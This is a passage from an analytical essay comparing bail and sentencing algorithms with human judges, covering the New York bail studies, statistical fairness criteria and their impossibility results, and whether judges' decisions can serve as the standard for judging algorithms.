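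Kleinberg and colleagues also tested more mundane explanations for the judges' poor performance. One was that full jails forced judges to release risky people, but the algorithm's gains were about the same when it had to match the city's release rate in every three-month period. Another was that judges meant to jail some people but set bail too low. However, among people released without having to pay bail, the riskiest 1% still missed court 59.2% of the time.

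The figures describe a court that follows the algorithm in every case. The paper presents them as a measure of what better predictions could achieve, and describes such a tool as an aid for courts. Judges often override the advice they receive, so the gains in real courts could be much smaller.

Ordinary logistic regression achieved most of the gain over the judges without advanced machine learning, although the gain from boosted trees was 25% larger. A further experiment suggests why even a simple method can beat the judges. The team trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the records, then used it to choose whom to detain, starting with the people it predicted judges were most likely to jail. This did better than the real judges and achieved roughly half the improvement of the algorithm trained on missed court dates.

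The predicted judge uses less information than real judges, who see the defendant. Its success implies that real judges' departures from their usual pattern made their decisions worse on average. In the earlier notation, the noise *ε* outweighed the unrecorded information *U*. Courtroom observations may still contain useful information, but New York's judges, taken together, lost more than they gained by responding to them.

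Judges also seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, citing the version published in 2018, report that judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. That looks like a mistake if the only question is who will return to court, though a judge might reasonably detain people at a lower level of risk when the charge is serious.

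### Whether the judges had other aims

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested their algorithm on several aims other than preventing missed court dates. The results for violence are reassuring. Although the algorithm predicted only missed court dates, using its ranking to detain as many people as the judges did would have reduced rearrests for violent crimes by 15%, and for murder, rape and robbery together by 13.3%. When they trained it on those three crimes instead, it reduced rearrests for them by 57.3% and still did better than the judges on missed court dates. These figures measure arrests rather than crimes, so the problem with proxies applies, although it is probably smaller for murder than for drug possession.

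Under the judges, 88.9% of the people detained belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 90.1% under the algorithm. Preventing the algorithm from detaining more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges did kept almost all of the gain. Stricter limits would have lowered the minority share below the judges' figure while still reducing missed court dates.

It was harder to test whether judges were weighing defendants' jobs and families, because the data contain neither. Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of sixteen judges were randomly chosen to receive bail guidelines based on predicted misconduct. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing risk against jobs and families would have had no reason to change.

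I find the inference weak even granting the result, because a judge can follow guidelines for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

 

A guideline from the court's leadership carries authority, and a judge who follows it has some protection if a released defendant does something terrible. Judges could have changed their decisions for these reasons even if they had already been weighing jobs and families sensibly. The study therefore does not show how much such concerns explain the judges' decisions.

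### A test that assumes less

The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test that allows judges to have different aims and to know things that the records omit. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024) applies it to the same New York records. A judge fails the test only if no combination of preferences and private information could make the judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

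Without further limits, every judge would pass the test, because her decisions could always be explained by a special preference for each type of defendant or by assuming that everyone she detained was certain to flee. The test therefore needs two restrictions. First, only certain characteristics, such as race and age, may affect how bad the judge thinks each kind of error is, while everything else, such as earlier missed court dates, may affect only her estimate of the risk. Second, assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released have to fit what happened when more lenient judges released similar people.

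A hypothetical example shows how a judge can fail. All the defendants are of the same race and age group, so by assumption the judge applies the same threshold to all of them.

1. From a group of 100 with low predicted risk, she releases 80, and 6 of them miss court.
2. Lenient judges who see a similar 100 release 95, and 8 of those miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have done so, at most 13 in 100 such defendants would miss court.
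3. Since 6 of those 13 are among the people our judge released, at most 7 of the 20 she detained would have missed court. Their average risk is 35% or less.
4. From a group with high predicted risk, she releases people who miss court 45% of the time.

A judge with accurate predictions and a threshold *t* releases people whose risk is below *t* and detains people whose risk is above it. The average risk of those she releases therefore can't exceed *t*, and the average risk of those she detains can't be lower than *t*. Here *t* would have to be at least 45% and at most 35%, which is impossible. Private information about individual defendants can't resolve the contradiction, because the averages already reflect whatever she knew.

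*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports results for the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. After a correction for testing many judges at once, five to eight of them (20% to 32%) failed. The lower figure comes from allowing judges' preferences to depend on the defendant's race and age, and the higher one from allowing them to depend on race and whether the charge was a felony. Both are minimums, since a judge can make mistakes and still pass.

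When the outcome was either a missed court date or a rearrest, at least 64% of judges failed. That figure deserves less weight because it relies partly on rearrests, which New York law did not require judges to predict. In another version, which let judges weigh missed court dates, violent rearrests and other rearrests separately, at least 20% failed.

The 20% in this finding is a share of judges. The test does not measure how much more accurate an algorithm would be, although Courthouse News reported that algorithms would be 20% more accurate than judges.

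The judges who failed underreacted to differences in risk, treating people with very low and very high predicted risk as more alike than they were. Their largest mistakes were all in the two lowest and two highest tenths of predicted risk, and every judge passed in the middle. This fits the earlier finding that judges released many of the riskiest defendants, and it suggests that an algorithm would help at the extremes of predicted risk.

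Rambachan simulated having an algorithm replace the judges who failed. He measured the result by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, and took the lowest value consistent with the data. Replacing the judges only in the cases at the two extremes never made the result worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them in all their cases improved the result at some weights but made it up to 25% worse at others. Full replacement made the result no better, or made it worse, when a needless detention had a weight between 0.3 and 0.8. So the case for fully replacing even judges who demonstrably make mistakes depends on a value judgement about how bad needless detention is.

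This conclusion is more cautious than that of Kleinberg and colleagues, and it rests on weaker assumptions. They pool the decisions of all judges. According to Rambachan, this approach can reveal judges' errors only if all judges have the same preferences and the same kind of private information, and if those preferences don't vary with the defendant's characteristics. His test examines each judge separately and requires none of these three assumptions.

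The assumption he keeps could still be wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which judges may learn about in court but which are missing from the data. A mother with small children and nobody to look after them may be more likely to miss a hearing, but jailing her also does more harm. A judge who released many such women out of mercy would appear to be misjudging their risk. A failed test therefore shows only that either the judge predicts badly or her preferences depend on something the test assumes they don't.

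The second possibility is a weak defence of New York's judges. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the law let judges consider family and work only as far as these helped predict the defendant's behaviour. A judge who released the mother out of mercy was pursuing an aim that the law had not given judges. Many people would still think the judge decided well, but they would have to defend the decision on moral grounds.

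Both studies also cover judges who sat more than a decade ago. In 2019 New York greatly changed its rules on when judges can set bail, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether their results hold under the new rules.

The results also do not carry over to the tools that courts have bought. The New York algorithms were trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the PSA adds up a few points for nine facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The PSA misclassified more defendants than the judges did and had a higher rate of false positives for reoffending. Following it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people.

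### Predictions in the laboratory

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving people and algorithms the same past cases, all with known outcomes. Participants, usually members of the public recruited online, read short descriptions with facts such as age and criminal history. They predict whether each person reoffended and are paid more for more accurate predictions. Because the only task is to predict, researchers don't have to guess what participants were trying to achieve.

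The best-known study of this kind, by Dressel and Farid (2018), found that untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. The result is still cited against the tool. *Psychological AI*, a paper on using psychology to design algorithms, says that COMPAS can't predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the participants probably succeeded because of the study's design, which told them immediately after each prediction whether they had been right. Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem (2020) replied with a study that included predictions without this feedback, and Biswas and colleagues (2020) also left it out. People were considerably less accurate without it.

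Feedback would matter so much because someone who learns the outcome of every case soon knows roughly how many people reoffend and which facts tend to go with reoffending. In effect, she trains on the data, as the algorithm did. A judge doesn't get this training. She may learn months later, if at all, that someone she released missed a hearing, and she never finds out what the people she detained would have done. This is the selective labels problem that researchers face, and it also prevents judges from learning from their mistakes.

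Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, drawing on Goel and colleagues (2021), identify another advantage that participants have over judges. Participants see only a few relevant facts, in the same form each time, while a judge has to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner. But participants lack a judge's experience and can't use information available only in court. A laboratory result can therefore overstate or understate how well humans predict, and it is weak evidence of what a particular judge would have predicted.

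In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that people and algorithms are hard to compare and that the results are mixed, both in the laboratory and in court records. They add that a credible result may reflect the particular tool the researchers tested. This seems right, so the usual question of whether algorithms predict better than judges is too general to answer. An algorithm trained on New York's records very probably ranked defendants better than New York's judges did before 2014, but the PSA seems to have done worse than the judges it was meant to help.

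### Whether accuracy makes a decision legitimate

Some critics think that even if an algorithm clearly outperformed judges, this would not justify using it. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and making decisions about them based on those predictions. Their examples include bail tools such as COMPAS. They argue that developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but that a recurring set of flaws, which are hard to fix with technology, cancels the supposed benefits. They would therefore presume any such system illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

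On this view, high accuracy alone is not a reason to detain anyone. The argument has force in bail cases because a tool may predict rearrest extremely well by learning where the police patrol, and a defendant could fairly object to being jailed for that. Training the model better would not remove the objection, because the fault lies in the choice of outcome to predict. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist and critic of such systems, told Courthouse News that "an algorithm is the opposite of a conversation" and that when to jail people before trial is a philosophical and political question.

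As long as the law makes release depend on what a defendant will do, somebody has to predict it, and a court that rejects the algorithm relies on the judge's prediction instead. Judges use the same arrest records, along with impressions that made New York's judges less accurate on average, and nobody asks them to publish their error rates before they take the bench. Their decisions can also be unfair in the ways critics fear from algorithms. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City was due to the disparate impact of release decisions, and they find evidence of racial bias.

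Most judges in the world make these predictions unaided, but New York's judges received a recommendation based on six simple questions, such as whether the defendant had a telephone and a local address. The algorithm outperformed judges who had this recommendation, although they seem to have given it little weight.

The reply works against people who reject algorithms as imperfect without considering judges, but it is weaker against the claim that accuracy can't make a decision legitimate, because it only compares two predictors. Both might fall short of what would justify jailing someone, and existing tools did fall short by the standard of Stevenson and Mayson's survey. If the objection is to jailing people on uncertain predictions, it applies to judges too, and the remedy would be to detain fewer people, whoever makes the prediction.

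In 2022 Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate, but the 2024 journal version of their paper says that it fails "on its own terms". The later wording makes the dispute more factual, because a system sold as accurate fails on its own terms only if it doesn't deliver what its sellers promise. The PSA's errors support the 2024 claim, but the New York simulations are evidence against it for one well-made algorithm.

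Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems reasonable, because the defendant goes to jail if the tool is wrong. A comparison with judges can meet part of that burden. A county would need to show that its tool is better than its own judges are today at predicting an outcome that doesn't mainly reflect policing. It would also have to defend jailing people at the level of risk where the tool recommends it, which a comparison of predictions can't do.

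## Errors that fall unequally on groups

A tool can predict better than a county's judges and still make most of its harmful mistakes about one group of people. Researchers have proposed many statistical tests for this imbalance, such as comparing the false positive rates of Black and white defendants. A tool that passes one of these tests will usually fail another, so a court needs a moral reason for choosing which test to require.

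### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe (now Equivant), which sold COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

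Both descriptions fitted the same data. The law professor Hellman (2020) explains in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that Northpointe compared what people with the same score went on to do, while ProPublica compared the scores of people who went on to do the same thing. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that the scores were roughly calibrated for each group, but the error rates were unequal wherever she put the cut-off for "high risk". The odds that COMPAS would wrongly rate a Black defendant high-risk were 2.6 times those for a white defendant, and 1.7 times after she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and current charge.

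### Why the two measures conflict

Four quantities describe how a tool performs for a group. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. Chouldechova shows that they are always related by

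FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting correct and wrong flags. The tool correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

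Suppose half of group A reoffends and a fifth of group B does. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend (its PPV), and the tool misses 30% of those who reoffend (its FNR). The formula then gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 47%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 12%, for group B. With 600 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
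|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffend, and the tool flags them | 210 | 84 |
| Do not reoffend | 300 | 480 |
| Do not reoffend, but the tool flags them | 140 | 56 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 12% |

More members of group A reoffend, so the tool correctly flags more of them. In both groups, every three correct flags come with two wrong ones, so group A also has more wrong flags. Because group A has fewer non-reoffenders, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged, even if nobody designed the tool to treat the groups differently.

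If a court adds six months to the sentence of everyone the tool flags, the gap means that people in group A who would not have reoffended serve about two months longer on average than their counterparts in group B.

A developer could close the gap in several ways, but each has a drawback. She could keep the PPV at 60% and flag so few people in group A that the group's false positive rate fell to 12%, but the tool would then miss more than 80% of the group's reoffenders. Chouldechova estimates that if COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants were lowered to the white rate in this way, the tool would miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

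The developer could also make the tool worse for group B, until it wrongly flagged 47% of the non-reoffenders there too. This would equalise both error rates, but 168 more people in group B would be wrongly flagged and nobody in group A would be better off. A flag in group B would be right only 27% of the time. Few people who object to unequal error rates want this outcome. In at least some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let the PPV differ somewhat between groups, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each. In the Broward data, allowing even a small difference in PPV makes it possible to bring the error rates much closer together.

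### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova's impossibility result follows from the formula. If a flag is equally reliable in two groups with different base rates, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for tools that report probabilities. They considered three conditions:

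- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people scored at 30% reoffend in group A and also in group B.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The three conditions can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly. Suppose that in both groups reoffenders have an average score of *x* and everyone else has an average score of *y*. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *x*). In group A, where *p* is 50%, *y* must equal 1 − *x*. In group B, where *p* is 20%, *y* must equal a quarter of 1 − *x*. Both can be true only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

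Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also prove that the conditions can't hold even approximately unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies however someone arrives at the scores, so a court would face the same conflict if it rejected the algorithm and had a judge estimate risk in her head.

The results do not settle which condition a court should give up, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan expressly make no recommendation. Some combinations of fairness measures also remain possible. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a condition called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its attractive properties. A tool can satisfy both Spanning and equal error rates. The theorems also take the base rates as given. In the Broward data these were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white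 defendants, but these figures depend on arrests and have the same faults as any other count that does.

These theorems show that fair prediction is impossible only if fairness requires all of the conflicting conditions. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, objects that people who speak of a "fairness tradeoff" assume that it does, and argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness.

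### Hellman on the ratio of errors

Hellman thinks Northpointe's measure, equal predictive value, has little bearing on fairness. She argues that it helps a court decide how much to trust a score, but fairness usually concerns what the court does, which also depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

A rule for action therefore contains a judgement about how bad each error is, and fairness requires applying the same judgement to everyone. Suppose juries could convict white defendants only if their guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants if they were more likely guilty than not. This would be discrimination, and one sign of it would be a different balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals in each group. Hellman proposes checking algorithms for the same sign by comparing each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate. In the two-group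 example, the ratio is about 1.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, as if the court worried more about missing reoffenders in group A and more about detaining people needlessly in group B.

Hellman concedes that an unequal ratio of errors can make a fair tool look unfair. Even if a court applies the same standard of proof to everyone, its ratio of errors will differ depending on whether the police arrest the first hundred people they meet or only people against whom they have strong evidence. A group's error rates reflect all its members, including the many whose cases are not close. She therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness and investigate, but not as something that itself makes the tool unfair.

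The investigation might find that the data are wrong because police arrest reoffenders from one group more readily, or that the data are right but reflect an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against a prisoner makes no factual mistake, but it makes him suffer again for having been a victim. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

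Hellman's main remedy is to make the tool more accurate by letting developers use race to decide which other facts count. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones, and a tool that ignores race would raise the risk scores of both. Many developers believe American law forbids this use of race, but she argues that the law is less of an obstacle than they think.

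### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden takes nearly the opposite view of calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He lists eleven criteria from the literature and argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate ten of them at once, which leaves only calibration within groups as a possible requirement of fairness.

In his example, each person receives a random weighted coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. The predictor reports each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

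| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal, but every rate in the table differs between the rooms. Hellman's ratio also differs: it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. But nobody has treated anyone unfairly because of their room. The predictor uses the right fact about each person, ignores the rooms, and can't be improved. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fifty-fifty and so harder to predict.

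Hedden admits that race is nothing like a room. But a single fair predictor with unequal error rates is enough to prove that fairness does not require equal rates, and his coin example provides one. Anyone who infers bias from ProPublica's figures alone has to answer this argument. In a reply they summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, other researchers accept that criteria such as equal error rates are not necessary for every system to be fair, but say they may still be necessary for some of the most widely used ones.

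The coin example is less helpful for judging compounding injustice, because chance put people in their rooms. The case would be different if the organiser disliked the people in room A and bent their coins towards heads, and everyone with a heads prediction had to pay a fine. The labels would be as accurate as before, but people in room A could fairly complain that the fine added to a wrong already done to them. Hedden thinks that in such cases the unfairness may lie in the background conditions or in how people use the prediction, and that the best remedy may be to change those. This seems correct about the predictor, but whoever sets the fine still has to decide whether to charge it, just as a court has to decide whether to detain someone because of a score. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, makes a related point about bail, that even equally good predictions for every group would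 not make the resulting decisions fair.

Hedden and Hellman disagree less than they seem to. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, and Hellman claims little more than that. They disagree mainly about calibration, which Hedden thinks is probably required for fair prediction. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that it is required, because we don't think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring.

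Calibration is not enough to make a tool fair. A tool that scored everyone in group A at 50% and everyone in group B at 20% would be perfectly calibrated if those were the groups' actual rates. A court with a threshold of 40% would then detain everyone in group A, even those with clean records, and release everyone in group B. Hedden agrees that fairness probably requires more, perhaps that a tool ignore group membership and anything that stands in for it. He and Hellman would give a developer conflicting advice on that last point.

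### How unequal the judges are

A court choosing between an algorithm and its judges has to compare the algorithm's inequality with the judges'. A gap in release rates between groups does not measure this inequality, because the groups may differ in risk, and the selective labels problem makes that difference hard to measure. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) addresses both problems by using the nearly random assignment of judges in New York City.

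The people a strict judge releases are safer than defendants in general, because she has detained many of the risky ones. The more lenient the judge, the more closely the people she releases resemble all defendants. The researchers extended this trend to an imaginary judge who releases everybody and so estimated the average risk of misconduct among Black and among white defendants. They then used these averages to correct the comparison of release rates for differences in risk.

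The correction removed about a third of the gap. The researchers call the remaining two-thirds disparate impact. A question-and-answer piece also titled *Measuring racial discrimination in bail decisions* reports that 87% of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants. Using a more elaborate model that needs further assumptions, the researchers attribute this partly to racial bias and partly to statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

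"Equally risky" here means that the defendants would have behaved the same way if released. The study therefore resembles ProPublica's analysis, which also compared people by what they did. As the coin example shows, even an unprejudiced judge who read every risk correctly could produce this kind of disparate impact, so prejudice may not account for all of the two-thirds. In the 2020 working paper, Arnold and colleagues attributed this part of the gap to "racial discrimination". The wording in the published abstract, disparate impact "regardless of its source", is safer.

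Whatever one thinks of the measure, it should apply equally to judges and algorithms. Anyone who faults COMPAS for unequal error rates, or excuses it because base rates differ, must treat New York's judges the same way. Many published comparisons don't make this possible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of eleven studies of bail tools, which found that the tools generally predicted about equally well for different racial groups, though three studies reported weaker predictions for defendants of colour. That review relied on the kind of measure Northpointe favoured, and a comparison of error rates might have given a different result.

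### Less unequal than the judges

An algorithm is not necessarily an improvement just because its errors are less unequal than the judges', as three invented judges illustrate. Each sees the same 600 people in group A and 600 in group B as the tool in the earlier example and, like the tool, misses 30% of the reoffenders in each group. The judges differ only in how many people they detain needlessly.

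| | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 47% | 12% | 35 |
| Judge Allen | 55% | 15% | 40 |
| Judge Brown | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Judge Clark | 40% | 2% | 38 |

Anyone who cares about these errors should consider replacing Judge Allen an improvement, because the algorithm makes fewer of them in both groups and narrows the gap between the groups. Bias in the algorithm would therefore be a strange reason to keep her. Replacing Judge Clark would also narrow the gap, but by needlessly detaining more people in each group, so the smaller gap would not be an improvement.

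Judge Brown is the hard case because her errors are much more equal than the algorithm's, but she needlessly detains 10 more people in group A and 88 more in group B. Keeping her would mean jailing those 98 people to bring the error rates closer together. A wide gap could cause harms that the table doesn't include, such as reinforcing the belief that people in group A are dangerous or making them distrust the courts. But these harms would have to be very large to justify jailing 98 more people, and more equal rates alone don't seem to justify it.

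Whom the comparison includes also matters. Much violent crime takes place between people of the same race, so a tool that catches more reoffenders in a minority group mostly protects other members of that group. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose work Hellman discusses, would ask whether the tool does the minority as a whole more good than harm. Hellman thinks the comparison should include only the Black and white people whom the tool scores. Huq's question seems unavoidable when a court weighs the effects of replacing its judges, because missed reoffenders harm their victims. But a man jailed because of a false positive gains nothing from his neighbours' safety, and it is hard to see why sharing their race should make his detention fairer.

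A court can put constraints on the algorithm it uses. In the New York simulations, limiting how many Black and Hispanic defendants the algorithm could detain barely reduced its advantage over the judges. Judges can be constrained too, and Arnold and colleagues' simulations suggest that release quotas for each race would greatly reduce the disparate impact of judges' decisions.

Such limits usually mean detaining people from different groups at different levels of risk. If the threshold were 60% for group A and 40% for group B, two defendants with a 50% risk would get different decisions because of their group. Under the earlier formula for the threshold, this makes sense only if the same error is worse in one group than in the other. One could argue that it is, because needlessly jailing someone is worse when an earlier injustice contributed to his high score. This argument would give a court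 a reason to use two thresholds, but the reason depends on a view about justice and can't be derived from the error rates.

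## Judges' own decisions as the standard

No later event shows whether a sentence was right, so the obvious way to test a sentencing algorithm is to compare its sentences with judges' sentences.

### The indistinguishability criterion

Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, states this test for choosing between two algorithms, α and β, and calls it the indistinguishability criterion. Under it, α is preferable to β if and only if α's sentences match, to a larger extent than β's, those that human judges would have given. If judges would give two years for a burglary, and α recommends two years while β recommends three, α does better in that case. By this standard, the best possible algorithm would give exactly the sentences that judges give.

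By the same idea, an algorithm is ready to replace judges once it gives the sentences they would have given. An algorithm can match a judge on this test but never do better, because any departure from the judge's sentence counts as a mistake.

Ryberg grants that the criterion has some appeal. If a machine is to take over a job, it seems reasonable to ask whether it can do what the people in the job now do. The criterion is also practical, because courts have records of thousands of sentences. A developer can keep some of them out of the training data, run the algorithm on those cases and see how often it agrees with the judges. Nobody has to decide first why the state punishes people, since a retributivist and a consequentialist can agree about what the judges in their county do.

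Judges' decisions also have an authority that a programmer's decisions do not. Legislatures often set a wide range of sentences for a crime and let the judge choose within it. And a judge who has sentenced hundreds of burglars may be able to tell how serious a burglary was without being able to write down a rule for it, and a model might learn this from her decisions.

A fair test has to use sentences from judges who had not seen the algorithm's recommendation, because a judge who has just read "ten months" may choose ten months partly because of it.

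### Copying a judge's mistake

Ryberg rejects the criterion because judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge gives an offender eight months in prison, but would have given six if she had not been biased. One algorithm recommends eight months and another recommends six. By this criterion, the first algorithm is better, although the second recommends the unbiased sentence. Ryberg cites many studies that found harsher treatment of black and brown people in the United States and elsewhere. Other studies found that irrelevant influences, such as a number the judge has recently heard, affect legal decisions.

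He compares sentencing with radiology. Hospitals want software that reads scans correctly even where radiologists get them wrong, and they would not count its disagreement with the radiologists in those cases as an error. The comparison is imperfect, because further tests can confirm that the software read a scan correctly, but no test can confirm that six months was the right sentence. In this example, though, we can tell without such a test that six months is better than eight, because we know that prejudice added the extra two.

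A defender of the criterion could change the standard to what judges would decide if they were free of bias. This deals with the example, but nobody has a record of those hypothetical decisions, and somebody would have to decide which influences are biases. A judge who gives a shorter sentence to a man with a steady job may be showing class prejudice, or she may be considering how much he would lose in prison.

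Averaging the decisions of many judges doesn't solve the problem either, because it evens out the differences between the judges but leaves any error they share. Suppose five judges would give the same man 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 months, and each has added a month because of his race. The average is 7 months, but without the bias it would be 6.

An algorithm trained to imitate judges can also outperform them, as one did with New York's bail judges. Each improvement would count as a failure to match the judges under the indistinguishability criterion.

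Comparing an algorithm's recommendations with judges' decisions can still identify a clearly bad algorithm, such as one that recommends life in prison for every theft. Ryberg replies that nobody needs a criterion to reject such an algorithm. The sentences recommended by algorithms a court would seriously consider are likely to differ by a few months, and judges' own errors may be just as large.

### When judges disagree

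The criterion also assumes that different judges would have given the same sentence. More than fifty years ago, the American judge Marvin Frankel described sentencing in the United States as "law without order" (O'Hear, 2010, *Appellate Review of Sentences*). He complained of "horrible disparities" between the sentences different judges imposed, and some states later adopted binding guidelines in response to critics like him.

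Kopf (2012) published figures for individual judges in the District of Nebraska. According to Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, one judge there gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases over four years. Ryberg cites similar findings from Massachusetts and California. How much of such a gap is due to the judge depends on how similar the cases were, since a judge who happened to be assigned the larger dealers would look harsh.

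Large differences between judges make it unclear what an algorithm should match. Suppose two judges each hear half of a court's drug cases, and for the same offence one always gives 12 months and the other 24. One algorithm copies the lenient judge, and another recommends the average, 18 months.

| Recommended sentence | Exact matches | Average distance from the judge's sentence | Average squared distance |
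|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 6 months | 72 |
| 18 months | 0% | 6 months | 36 |

The first algorithm is better if we count exact matches, and the two are equal on average distance. If we square the distances, which gives more weight to large ones, the second algorithm is better, though neither judge would ever give its sentence. To choose between these measures, a court must decide whether one large departure from a judge's sentence is worse than two smaller ones, and it can't decide that from the judges' records.

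### Magistrates in Houston

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well simple rules can reproduce judges' decisions and how much the judges disagree with each other. It studies bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After hearing from the prosecution and a public defender, a magistrate there chooses between a personal bond, which frees the defendant without payment, and a secured bond, which requires money. The researchers excluded cases that the county's rules or an earlier screening had already settled, which left about 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates from 2020 to 2025. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of these decisions.

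The researchers modelled each magistrate with decision trees, which are short flowcharts of questions such as whether the defendant is over 24. Very different trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so they used a program that finds all the trees that fit well. It found between 7 and 1,188 per magistrate. Each magistrate's best tree matched from about 60% to 99% of their decisions, with a median of 78%.

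Next, the researchers removed every case that all of a magistrate's good trees got wrong, about 18% of the total. They then fitted new trees, with at most five questions in a row, to the remaining cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the magistrate's decisions in those cases. The researchers conclude that the magistrates generally behave algorithmically.

Removing the hardest cases makes the magistrates look more predictable than they are. If a tree matches 85% of decisions in the remaining 82% of cases and none in the removed cases, it matches only about 70% of all decisions. To justify the removal, the researchers examined 100 of the removed cases by hand and attributed all of them to noise in the data. Some had forms filled in wrongly, and others involved crimes in other counties that were missing from the database.

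In the remaining cases, the magistrate had relied on details that the database lacked. In one pair of cases, two men were charged with the same class of family assault. The first had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the second had repeatedly punched his wife and hit his three-month-old child. Only the first man got a personal bond. The missing details are noise for the researchers' purposes, but they were the court's reason for treating the men differently. An algorithm trained on this database to copy the magistrate's decisions would have treated the two men alike.

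The copy could also reproduce a magistrate's prejudice. Whether the defendant was African American was among the fifteen most important variables for 12 of the 21 magistrates. This doesn't prove prejudice, because race may be correlated with facts missing from the data. But if prejudice was the reason, a more accurate copy would reproduce more of it.

The magistrates also followed different rules. Age mattered to all of them, but a tree that predicted one magistrate's decisions well often predicted another's badly. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two of the magistrates made opposite predictions 94% of the time.

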